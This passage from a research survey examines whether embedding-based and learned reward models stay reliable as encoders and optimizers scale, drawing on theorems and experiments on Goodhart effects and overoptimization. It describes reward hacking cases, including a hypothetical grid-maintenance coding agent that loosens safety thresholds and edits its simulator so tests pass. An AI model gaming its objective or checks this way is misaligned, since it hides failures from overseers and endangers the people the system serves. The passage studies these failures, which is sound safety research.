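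The training objective mattered much more. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ImageNet almost equally well, at 77.9% and 77.6%, but matched people's answers 52.8% and 45.8% of the time because their loss functions differed. Training data also mattered, most clearly after the researchers fitted the linear transformation to human answers and tested it on different objects. All the image-text models then reached about 60% to 61%, even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubted that more data of the same kind would close the remaining gap.

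This need not contradict the finding that larger CLIP models give better rewards, because the tests differ. The kneeling experiments compared images with a text, which is the comparison CLIP is trained to make. The odd-one-out task compares images with each other, so it is more relevant to goal images like those in *DINO-WM*. But its triplets are random, and *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) notes that the answers therefore mostly reflect broad categories, such as animals and vehicles. A robot's camera images, in contrast, usually show the same few objects in different arrangements.

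### Training encoders on human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues separated broad from fine distinctions in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people for three kinds of triplet. The table shows how often encoders matched the majority answer before and after training with a method called AligNet.

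| Triplet | Before | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three images from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

(An encoder can exceed the last column because a majority is more predictable than any one person.)

The encoders could already find category boundaries, but they did badly at relating different categories to each other. One ordinary image classifier placed pictures of lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The general-purpose models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better encoders, but did far worse than encoders trained with AligNet.

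AligNet begins with a large image-text encoder, SigLIP So400m. A linear transformation fitted to the THINGS answers raises its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. The transformed encoder then labels ten million new triplets of ImageNet pictures, and other encoders are trained to reproduce its labels. After this training, the encoders place lizards closer to other animals, and they are better at classifying images from a single example in 32 of 40 tests.

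Size alone again did not help. Before AligNet, the smallest of three classifiers trained on ImageNet matched people on THINGS 39.3% of the time, and the largest 34.8%. After AligNet, the largest was slightly ahead, at 60.8% against 59.4%. SigLIP So400m was one point better than a smaller SigLIP model on THINGS, but worse on two other sets of human judgements.

More recent work fits this pattern. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) trains models on odd-one-out answers and uses a text prompt to specify the kind of similarity. After this training, larger models agree with people more in most model families, so size appears to help once models have learned from human judgements which similarities count. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), six vision models without that training generally agreed with people less on broad similarity than on fine visual similarity.

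Human judgements of similarity are an imperfect target because they vary between people, cultures and situations. Muttenthaler and colleagues' encoders don't account for context, though *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports gains from adding it.

### A concept can be present without moving the score

CLIP ViT-L/14 improved from 46.7% to 60.6% without any change to the encoder. The linear transformation only rescaled and mixed the embedding's existing coordinates, so much of the information about human categories was already in the embedding but had too little influence on cosine similarity.

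A hypothetical encoder that outputs two coordinates shows how this happens. The first coordinate describes the floor, and the second is 1 if the robot is kneeling and 0 if it is standing. The goal image is embedded as (0, 1).

| Camera image | Embedding | Squared distance to goal | After multiplying the second coordinate by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, different floor | (3, 1) | 9 | 9 |
| Standing, same floor as the goal | (0, 0) | 1 | 16 |

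A linear probe (a linear model trained to predict one fact from an embedding) could use the second coordinate to tell kneeling from standing every time. But the standing robot still scores better on raw distance, so an agent rewarded with this distance would gain more from finding the right floor than from kneeling. Something like this could explain why Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid never learned to cross its arms. The encoder might represent the pose but give it little weight.

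*Representation biases* (2025) shows how large the imbalance can be in a network trained to report two features, one easy to compute and one hard. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The average squared distance between two random embeddings is twice their total variance, so the easy feature contributed at least ten times as much to a typical squared distance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that such biases can make a network look more similar to one that computes entirely different features than to one that computes the same features.

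*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that if two sets of embeddings have nearly the same shape, the best linear readouts from them must also be close. Close readouts also imply nearly the same shape when most of the variance lies in a few directions. A good probe result is therefore weak evidence that distances are good in a high-dimensional embedding, where a feature can be easy to read and still contribute very little to the distance.

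Wentworth's argument also doesn't fully support embedding-based objectives, because it includes a separate step in which feedback picks out the right concept. Cosine similarity to a frozen goal embedding skips that step and uses whatever weights pretraining gave each feature.

### Typical images and the best match

For ordinary photographs, the evidence suggests that large encoders trained on varied data represent many of the categories people use. Increasing an encoder's size does not reliably bring the distances between its embeddings closer to human judgements, but a modest amount of human data can bring them much closer.

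The human tests are much weaker evidence about the image that scores highest. The 1,854 THINGS pictures can form about a billion triplets, but nobody searched for pictures that would expose an encoder's mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested AligNet on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This test is harder, but it used the same photographs for every encoder, whereas an agent that optimizes a score searches for images that score highly under its own encoder.

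*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) looked for each item's nearest neighbour in collections of up to 15 million image-caption pairs, once with DINOv2 and once with a language model. As the collection grew, both searches often found a better match, but they stopped returning the same one. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap between models' neighbour lists stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection. Ten neighbours are the top 1% of a thousand items but the top 0.00007% of 15 million, so two models' top 1% can still overlap even when their nearest neighbours differ.

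In that experiment, the disagreement was mostly harmless because the collections held ordinary web images and both top-ranked images could be good matches. But an agent can create new images by rearranging what the camera sees, and agreement on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how the encoder will rank these new images.

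## Why might a more accurate objective still fail under a stronger optimizer?

A larger encoder makes false positives rarer, but a stronger optimizer examines more states and so has more chances to find one. An objective can therefore become more accurate while its highest-scoring reachable state becomes worse. How bad this gets depends on what kind of errors the encoder makes, and some kinds are nearly harmless.

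### Counting false positives

Suppose that a fraction ε of the states an agent could aim for are false positives, and that each of them outscores every real success, as the poster of a kneeling robot did. The agent draws n candidates at random and takes the one with the highest score. It ends up with a false positive whenever its draw contains one, which happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

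For ε = 10⁻⁶, or one state in a million, P is about 0.9% with 9,000 candidates and 63% with a million. P depends almost entirely on the product εn, the expected number of false positives in the agent's draw.

If the encoder becomes ten times more accurate (ε = 10⁻⁷) but the search becomes a hundred times larger, the risk still rises. The agent that drew 9,000 candidates now draws 900,000, and its risk rises from 0.9% to 8.6%. The agent that drew a million now draws 100 million, and its risk rises from 63% to 99.995%. If the search had stayed the same size, the better encoder would have cut the 0.9% risk to 0.09%. Accuracy has to improve as fast as the search grows to keep the risk constant.

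Random draws are also a poor way to search. Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible plans is a false positive. An agent drawing plans at random needs about 727,000 draws for an even chance of finding it. But if every choice that matches this plan raises the score a little, an agent that flips one choice at a time and keeps the improvements reaches it in at most 20 flips. An extremely rare state can therefore be easy to find if the score rises steadily towards it. Directed search also finds real successes faster, so it does harm only where the score peaks in the wrong place.

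Better optimizers can also find new behaviour. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, for which an improved method found a cartwheeling motion that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. The fraction ε is taken over the states that a particular agent can reach, so giving a robot a working hand can change ε even if the encoder stays the same. An encoder's error rate on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor estimate of ε.

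### Selecting on noise

The count assumes the worst about every error. For a milder case, write the score of a candidate as U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the encoder's error. Let V and X be independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The expected true value of a candidate with score u is then

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Suppose the score U is the true value V plus an independent error X, and both V and X are normally distributed. The best prediction of V from U is then a straight line with slope Cov(V, U)/Var(U). Because V and X are independent, Cov(V, U) equals Var(V), and Var(U) is the sum of the two variances. If both variances are 1, the slope is 1/2, so on average half of any gain in score is a gain in true value. If a better encoder cuts the error variance to 0.25, that share rises to 1/1.25, or 80%.

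The table shows this for an agent that chooses the highest-scoring of n candidates. Each cell gives the chosen candidate's expected score, then its expected true value.

| Candidates | Error variance 1 | Error variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55, of which 1.77 is real | 2.80, of which 2.24 is real |
| 10,000 | 5.45, of which 2.72 is real | 4.31, of which 3.44 is real |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88, of which 3.44 is real | 5.44, of which 4.35 is real |

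The harder the agent searches, the more its score overstates the true value. But the true value rises too, because the slope is positive however large the error variance is. This kind of error makes the search less productive than it appears, but it never makes the average outcome worse. A better encoder also helps a lot here. With 10,000 candidates, the encoder with the smaller error does as well as the other does with a million. Someone who expects scale to solve the problem is in effect assuming that encoder errors are of this kind.

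### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of optimizing an imperfect objective depends heavily on the shape of the error's distribution. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) A distribution is heavy-tailed if Pr(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. If two independent heavy-tailed variables have a large sum, usually one of them is extreme, whereas two independent normal variables with a large sum are usually both fairly large.

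In the next table, V is again a standard normal variable, and the agent picks at random among candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. The heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability (1 + x)⁻³.

| Score threshold | True value, normal error of variance 1 | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.28 |
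| 100 | 50.01 | 0.03 |

Up to a threshold of 2, the two encoders produce indistinguishable results. Beyond that, a higher score mostly indicates a larger error, and the selected candidate's true value falls back to 0, the average for an unselected candidate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens in the limit whenever the error is independent of V and meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, which overstates the result, because the agent loses all its earlier gains but ends up no worse off than if it had not optimized.

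They mainly challenge a standard safeguard, which penalizes a policy for its KL divergence from the policy it started from. This divergence measures, in nats, how much the policy's behaviour has changed. The penalty does little to constrain the policy when the error is heavy-tailed. With the error above, the starting policy exceeds a threshold of 1,000 about once in a billion tries. A policy that exceeds it once in a thousand tries raises its average score by more than 1, yet has moved only about 0.013 nats. With a threshold of a million, the same increase requires only about 0.00003 nats. In general, a policy can reach any average score at any KL divergence above zero, however small, without being any more useful.

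Embedding-based objectives have some protection here because cosine similarity can't exceed 1 and a distance can't fall below 0, so neither score has an unlimited upper tail. Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward. They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language and mostly found roughly normal distributions. When they searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated, the best they found would have added less than 0.03 to a policy's average reward if used 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. Their theorem is therefore weak evidence against CLIP or DINOv2 rewards. But a bound on the score only limits how far a false positive can outscore a real success, and an agent that always takes the maximum will choose the false positive even if it scores only slightly higher.

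### Errors that depend on the state

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, as Kwa and colleagues point out, because published experiments find that true quality falls as optimization continues, which independent, light-tailed error can't explain. They suspect that whatever produces a large error in a reward model also tends to make the output worse.

Even an objective that is right on average for every level of true value can fail this way. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 where V lies between −1 and 1 and zero everywhere else. An excellent candidate, with V above 6, turns up about once in a billion draws, while a mediocre one, with V between −1 and 1, gets a score above 6 through error about once in 800, so nearly all the top scores belong to mediocre candidates. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting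 true value as 0. It should be 1, because a mediocre candidate needs the least error to pass a very high threshold when V is close to 1, but their conclusion that no amount of selection gets the agent past the mediocre range still holds.

Optimization can make outcomes worse than no optimization only if the score's large errors fall on harmful states. Suppose the score is exactly right for 99.9% of candidates, whose true values are standard normal. The remaining 0.1% are states like a wrecked room that looks perfect on camera, with a true value of −5 and a score of 7. The overall correlation between score and true value is 0.93. If a better encoder makes such states ten times rarer, the correlation rises to 0.99. The table gives the expected true value of the best-scoring candidate.

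| Candidates | Correlation 0.93 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | −1.97 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | −5.00 | −1.74 |
| 100,000 | −5.00 | −5.00 |

The better encoder gives a better outcome at every level of search until both encoders have failed completely. It also takes about ten times as many candidates to fail. A comparison using 100 candidates would show only the improvement. The negative entries are reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, with random draws as the base policy.

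### Can any proxy be safe to optimize?

These examples show what can go wrong with invented numbers. Several theorems try to establish how generally it happens.

The strictest result, from Skalse and colleagues, is an impossibility result about unhackable proxies, which never rank two policies in the opposite order to the intended reward. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each state and action multiplied by how often the policy visits it. A policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and a reward function is a direction in that space. If two reward functions point in different directions, some step in the space raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Any set of policies with room to step in every direction therefore contains two policies that the reward functions rank oppositely. This is still true when the set is restricted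 to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

When an agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable, meaning that no switch between policies raises the proxy while lowering the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail that remains. Skalse and colleagues also prove that every finite list of policies has a useful, unhackable proxy that isn't a copy of the intended reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition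 missing from that result, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

The result covers every embedding-based objective, regardless of encoder size, as long as the agent chooses from a continuous range of policies. But it only concerns whether the objective ranks some worse policy above a better one. An agent might never move from the better policy to the worse one, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

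### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make stronger assumptions and reach a stronger conclusion. In their model, resources are limited and the person wants more of every attribute, but the agent's objective increases with only some attributes and ignores the rest.

One example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16, and its objective counts only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first and reaches its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). But the recommender can still raise its score by increasing revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two attributes. The score is highest at (7.07,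 7.07, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

How far utility can fall depends on how low the ignored attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually drops below any given level if two conditions hold. First, at least one ignored attribute must be able to get bad enough. Second, the feasible states above any given utility must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can satisfy this second condition. The theorem holds whether the objective leaves out one attribute or a hundred, so it still applies to an encoder that represents more of what people care about, unless that encoder represents everything.

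Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that more of each rewarded attribute is always better, an important mismatch with goal images and goal texts, where similarity peaks at the goal. A robot may still sacrifice the furniture for a slightly closer match, but once it has matched the goal embedding, it gains nothing by diverting more resources. They also show that the loss disappears if the agent leaves the ignored attributes as they were, and that a person who keeps revising the objective can secure steady gains from an agent that wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too fast.

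### Low average error and high regret

A related problem is that low training error in a reward learned from data doesn't ensure a good policy. Fluri and colleagues developed a theory of why in 2025. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), they measure the damage as normalized regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable value divided by the difference between the best and worst values. A regret of 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible.

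A learned reward can have a low average error and still fail under a stronger optimizer. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and one state makes up a millionth of the training data. If the learned reward gives this state 1 when it deserves 0, and is right everywhere else, its average error is 0.000001. But a policy that steers to that state and stays there can have a regret of 1. More generally, an average error of h allows an error of h/d in a state that makes up a share d of the data. Scale reduces h, but a more capable agent can reach states with a smaller d, including states absent from the data, where the training error doesn't measure accuracy at all. EPIC distance, which Rocamonde and colleagues used to compare encoders, has the same weakness.

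### How much an objective has to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about human preferences an objective would have to contain for a highly capable agent to optimize it safely. In their model, a designer has a true reward r\*, which gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1, but the agent receives a proxy r̂. The agent learns exactly how its environment works, then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns this, so nobody can adapt it to what turns out to be possible.

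The mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, I(r\*; r̂), measures how much information the proxy contains about the true reward. If the designer sends the agent a k-bit message about their preferences and the agent builds the proxy from it, k must be at least I(r\*; r̂). For an embedding-based objective, the message would include everything about human preferences that pretraining put into the encoder, plus the goal text or image.

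Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between what an uninformed policy achieves and what a capable agent achieves with an uninformed reward. The latter has an average value V̄ and a standard deviation σ̄. The main theorem is that an objective whose expected performance is at least V† must satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. Here it measures how much better the agent's choice has to be than an arbitrary outcome. The number p is the highest attainability of any outcome, where an outcome's attainability is the probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome would get it.

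The simplest case illustrates the formula. Each outcome is safe with probability 0.01 and attainable with probability 0.001, independently. The proxy ranks all the outcomes, and the agent goes down the list until it finds one it can attain. It usually passes about a thousand entries, and the designer can't tell in advance where it will stop. To make the result safe half the time, about half of the first thousand entries have to be safe, instead of the usual 1%. That takes D(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or about 2.3 bits, per entry, and about 2,300 bits in total. The total grows as individual outcomes get harder to attain, because the objective has to cover more places where the agent might stop.

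Marklund and colleagues argue that both factors can be very large in practice. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but there are too many others to list. In this example, an outcome is the agent's whole future stream of prompts, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of these descriptions.

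### Where the theorem is weakest

The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about the others. Encoders are designed to avoid this situation. If CLIP gives similar embeddings to two pictures of a kneeling robot, a goal text that fits one will also fit the other.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which divides outcomes into cells. Rewards are the same throughout a cell and independent between cells. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that p may still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. This seems plausible for the whole future of a software company, but much less plausible for "the robot is kneeling and nothing else in the room has changed", a cell that a competent robot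 could reach almost every time. With p = 0.99 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound falls from 2,300 bits to 2.4, which any goal text can supply. A fixed objective can be safe if it points to one good, broad and reliably attainable kind of outcome.

The size of the bound also matters in intermediate cases. If p is one in a billion and each entry requires 2.3 bits, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. If each of CLIP's 400 million training captions contained 50 bits of relevant information, the captions would contain 2.5 gigabytes of it. The claim that the bound is "impractically large" therefore depends on estimates of p and of how rare safe outcomes are, and nobody has measured either for a real task. The comparison doesn't show that CLIP meets the bound, because most of what captions contain has nothing to do with what people want from robots.

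Two further assumptions make the result pessimistic. The first is that what the agent can bring about is unrelated to what people value, whereas people have arranged much of their surroundings so that good outcomes are easy to reach. The second is that the agent maximizes the proxy perfectly. Also, an objective with too little information has an expected value below the threshold, but it could still turn out well in a particular environment.

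### Limiting the agent instead

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the uninformed policies that perform best on average and let the agent shift probability towards those with a higher proxy reward. To do this, they multiply each policy's probability by e^(λf), where f is its expected proxy reward and λ is the optimization pressure, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. At λ = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and as λ grows the agent approaches full maximization.

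For any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some λ above 0 let the agent do better than the uninformed policies, provided that some of those policies are sometimes better than others. Marklund and colleagues prove this by building a proxy from a shrunken true reward plus independent normal noise, then showing that a little optimization pressure raises the expected true value, even though the agent is partly selecting on noise. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and a safe amount of pressure exist, but a designer who already has a CLIP reward can't use it to determine whether that reward is such a proxy or where to stop optimizing.

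In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same researchers define catastrophe with different reference points. The upper one is the value if nobody deploys the agent, V₀. The lower one, V⊥, is the value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, it might be a world where every block is chosen at random, with no trace of the city that players had built. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

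V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

In the paper's gridworld example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefit. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below V₀, but only by a tiny η. The paper offers no new theorem about when catastrophe happens, but it helps separate whether the agent picks a false positive from how much of what people value it destroys in the process, two questions that are easy to conflate under the word "fail".

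### Does the argument need an unlimited agent?

A limited search can be enough to cause this failure. In the count, the problem starts when εn gets close to 1, and in the wrecked-room example, 1,000 candidates were enough. The theorems about limits reach their most extreme conclusions only under indefinite or perfect optimization, but true value often begins to fall long before then. In the recommender example, it fell as soon as the score passed the point where all four attributes were equal.

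Reach matters much more. If an agent can bring about only 10,000 distinct states and none of them is a false positive, no amount of search will find one, and ε is exactly zero. The simulated humanoid that learned to kneel may have been close to this situation, since it could move only its own body. Catastrophe takes more reach than an ordinary failure. A robot arm bolted to a bench may put the wrong object in a bowl every time, but it can't bring the world anywhere near V⊥.

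A short planning horizon also limits the damage, at least from errors in a world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result to planners that have the right reward but the wrong predictions, then asks when serious mistakes are impossible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and δ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities. The model is guaranteed never to reverse the order of two policies by more than a margin m, in both the model and reality, as long as the effective planning horizon is no longer than

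H = ½ [ (1 + m) + √((1 − m)² + 4m/δ) ]

For m = 1 and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed horizon H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate raises H to 101 steps. The guarantee improves with accuracy, but making the horizon ten times longer requires about a hundred times more accuracy.

Open-ended maximization is the easiest assumption for a designer to drop. Suppose 1% of random candidates are real successes and one in a million is a false positive. An agent that accepts a random candidate scoring above a threshold that both kinds pass will choose a false positive about once in 10,000 times, no matter how many candidates it could have examined. An agent that examines a million candidates and picks the highest-scoring one will choose a false positive 63% of the time. Bounded tasks with a "good enough" level are therefore much safer than the general argument suggests. This advantage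 shrinks on harder tasks, which are also the ones for which people most want capable agents. If only one candidate in 10 million is a real success, false positives outnumber successes by ten to one, and the agent that accepts anything above the threshold will be wrong about 91% of the time.

Nobody has proved that every fixed embedding-based objective fails once the agent is capable enough. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to nearly all of them, but it shows only that a bad trade exists somewhere. The theorems that predict actual harm assume objectives without a peak, unrelated rewards for different outcomes, or errors of a particular shape. No theorem is needed if an agent can produce the goal's exact camera image without achieving the goal, for example with a screen in front of the lens, because an encoder of any size will give the fake a perfect score. For agents that can't do this,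 failure becomes more likely as they can reach more outcomes and search harder, but a better encoder can offset this if ε falls faster than n grows.

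## What happens when the reward model or the agent is made stronger?

Experiments can measure whether accuracy improves fast enough to keep up with a stronger search. The most careful measurements come from language models, where researchers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimize another language model against its scores. Experiments with images and robots are less systematic, and some of their results conflict.

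### A reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first systematic measurement. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests the researchers wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each smaller model served as a proxy, and the researchers could check the true quality of the optimized answers at any point by scoring them with the gold model.

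They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights to raise the score. They measured optimization pressure by KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000 and about 10 nats when n is 60,000.

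Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gold score relative to the starting policy. The results fit two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how quickly true quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors bend the curve downwards. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The decline in the gold score is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

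Independent, normally distributed noise can't produce a fall like this. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops improving the answers.

### A larger proxy moves the peak

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, with height α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with height β exp(α/β − 1).

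The coefficients changed smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and β fell. The table shows the effect of a lower β, using invented coefficients with α = 1 throughout.

| Method and proxy | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL where the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, smaller proxy | 0.25 | 4 nats | 1.00 | 16 nats |
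| Best-of-n, larger proxy | 0.125 | 16 nats | 2.00 | 64 nats |
| Reinforcement learning, smaller proxy | 0.5 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 | 55 nats |
| Reinforcement learning, larger proxy | 0.4 | 20 nats | 1.79 | 148 nats |

For best-of-n, halving β moves the peak from about 150 candidates to about 24 million. Someone who never samples more than a few thousand answers would see the gold score rise the whole way and might conclude that the larger proxy is safe to optimize. For reinforcement learning, cutting β by only a fifth almost triples the divergence at the peak. These large benefits support the view that scale helps. But the gold score still peaks somewhere if β is above zero, and reinforcement learning can cover distances that best-of-n can't reach with a practical number of samples.

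If β kept falling with the logarithm of size, it would reach zero at some finite size and the peak would vanish. The largest proxy measured was only half the size of the gold model, so we can't tell whether this would happen. Even a vanishing peak would be hard to interpret, because the proxies and the gold model come from the same GPT-3 family, and a large enough proxy with enough labels might just copy the gold model. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the remaining gap between the labels and what people actually want.

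The amount of labelled data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to a search over 1,000 answers, whatever their size and amount of training data. If that is right, average accuracy predicts robustness better than the worst-case arguments suggest, at least for searches of that strength. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, worked only like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score available at any given divergence.

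Larger reward models also help when researchers retrain the reward model between rounds of optimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), reward models with 160 million parameters led to better gold scores across rounds than ones with 70 million.

### How much data a larger budget needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). More precisely, no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

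Δ = σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The reasoning is close to the earlier example of selection on noise. The best of N independent normal values is about σ√(2 log N) above average, and picking it uses about log N nats. A limit of K nats therefore allows a gain of up to σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. In the model, the comparisons contain no information about any other response, so they can't guide a policy that searches beyond these.

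Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting K to about log(pM), so doubling the usable budget requires squaring pM. Taking p as 1 for simplicity, 10,000 comparisons support a budget of about 9.2 nats, and a budget of 18.4 nats needs 100 million. The gain rises only by a factor of √2, or about 41%, for ten thousand times the data.

To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they searched up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score along the way. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from √log M, although √log M fit better for the largest proxy. Under both curves, returns to data diminish steeply.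 The experiments test how the best gain grows with data, while the rule for choosing K rests mainly on the theory.

The theory also predicts that, with an ideal proxy, an excessive budget is wasted but harmless, because the policy runs out of information and its gain levels off. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured occurs because real proxies give confident scores to answers they have no information about.

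### Stronger agents against a fixed reward

Gao and colleagues also varied the agent's size, optimizing language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimization. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results, but two agent sizes are very little evidence for a trend.

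In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks, which were controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policy networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. For five of the nine functions, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward but less of the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

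One of the sudden drops happened at a highway merge similar to the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation, again with average speed as the proxy. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed traffic a little, while networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. The change was as abrupt as the jump in Rocamonde and colleagues' success at kneeling, but it made performance worse, and it was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

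Pan and colleagues also varied capabilities other than network size. In Riverraid, longer training improved the true reward at first and then reduced it. In the traffic simulation, letting the policy choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline.

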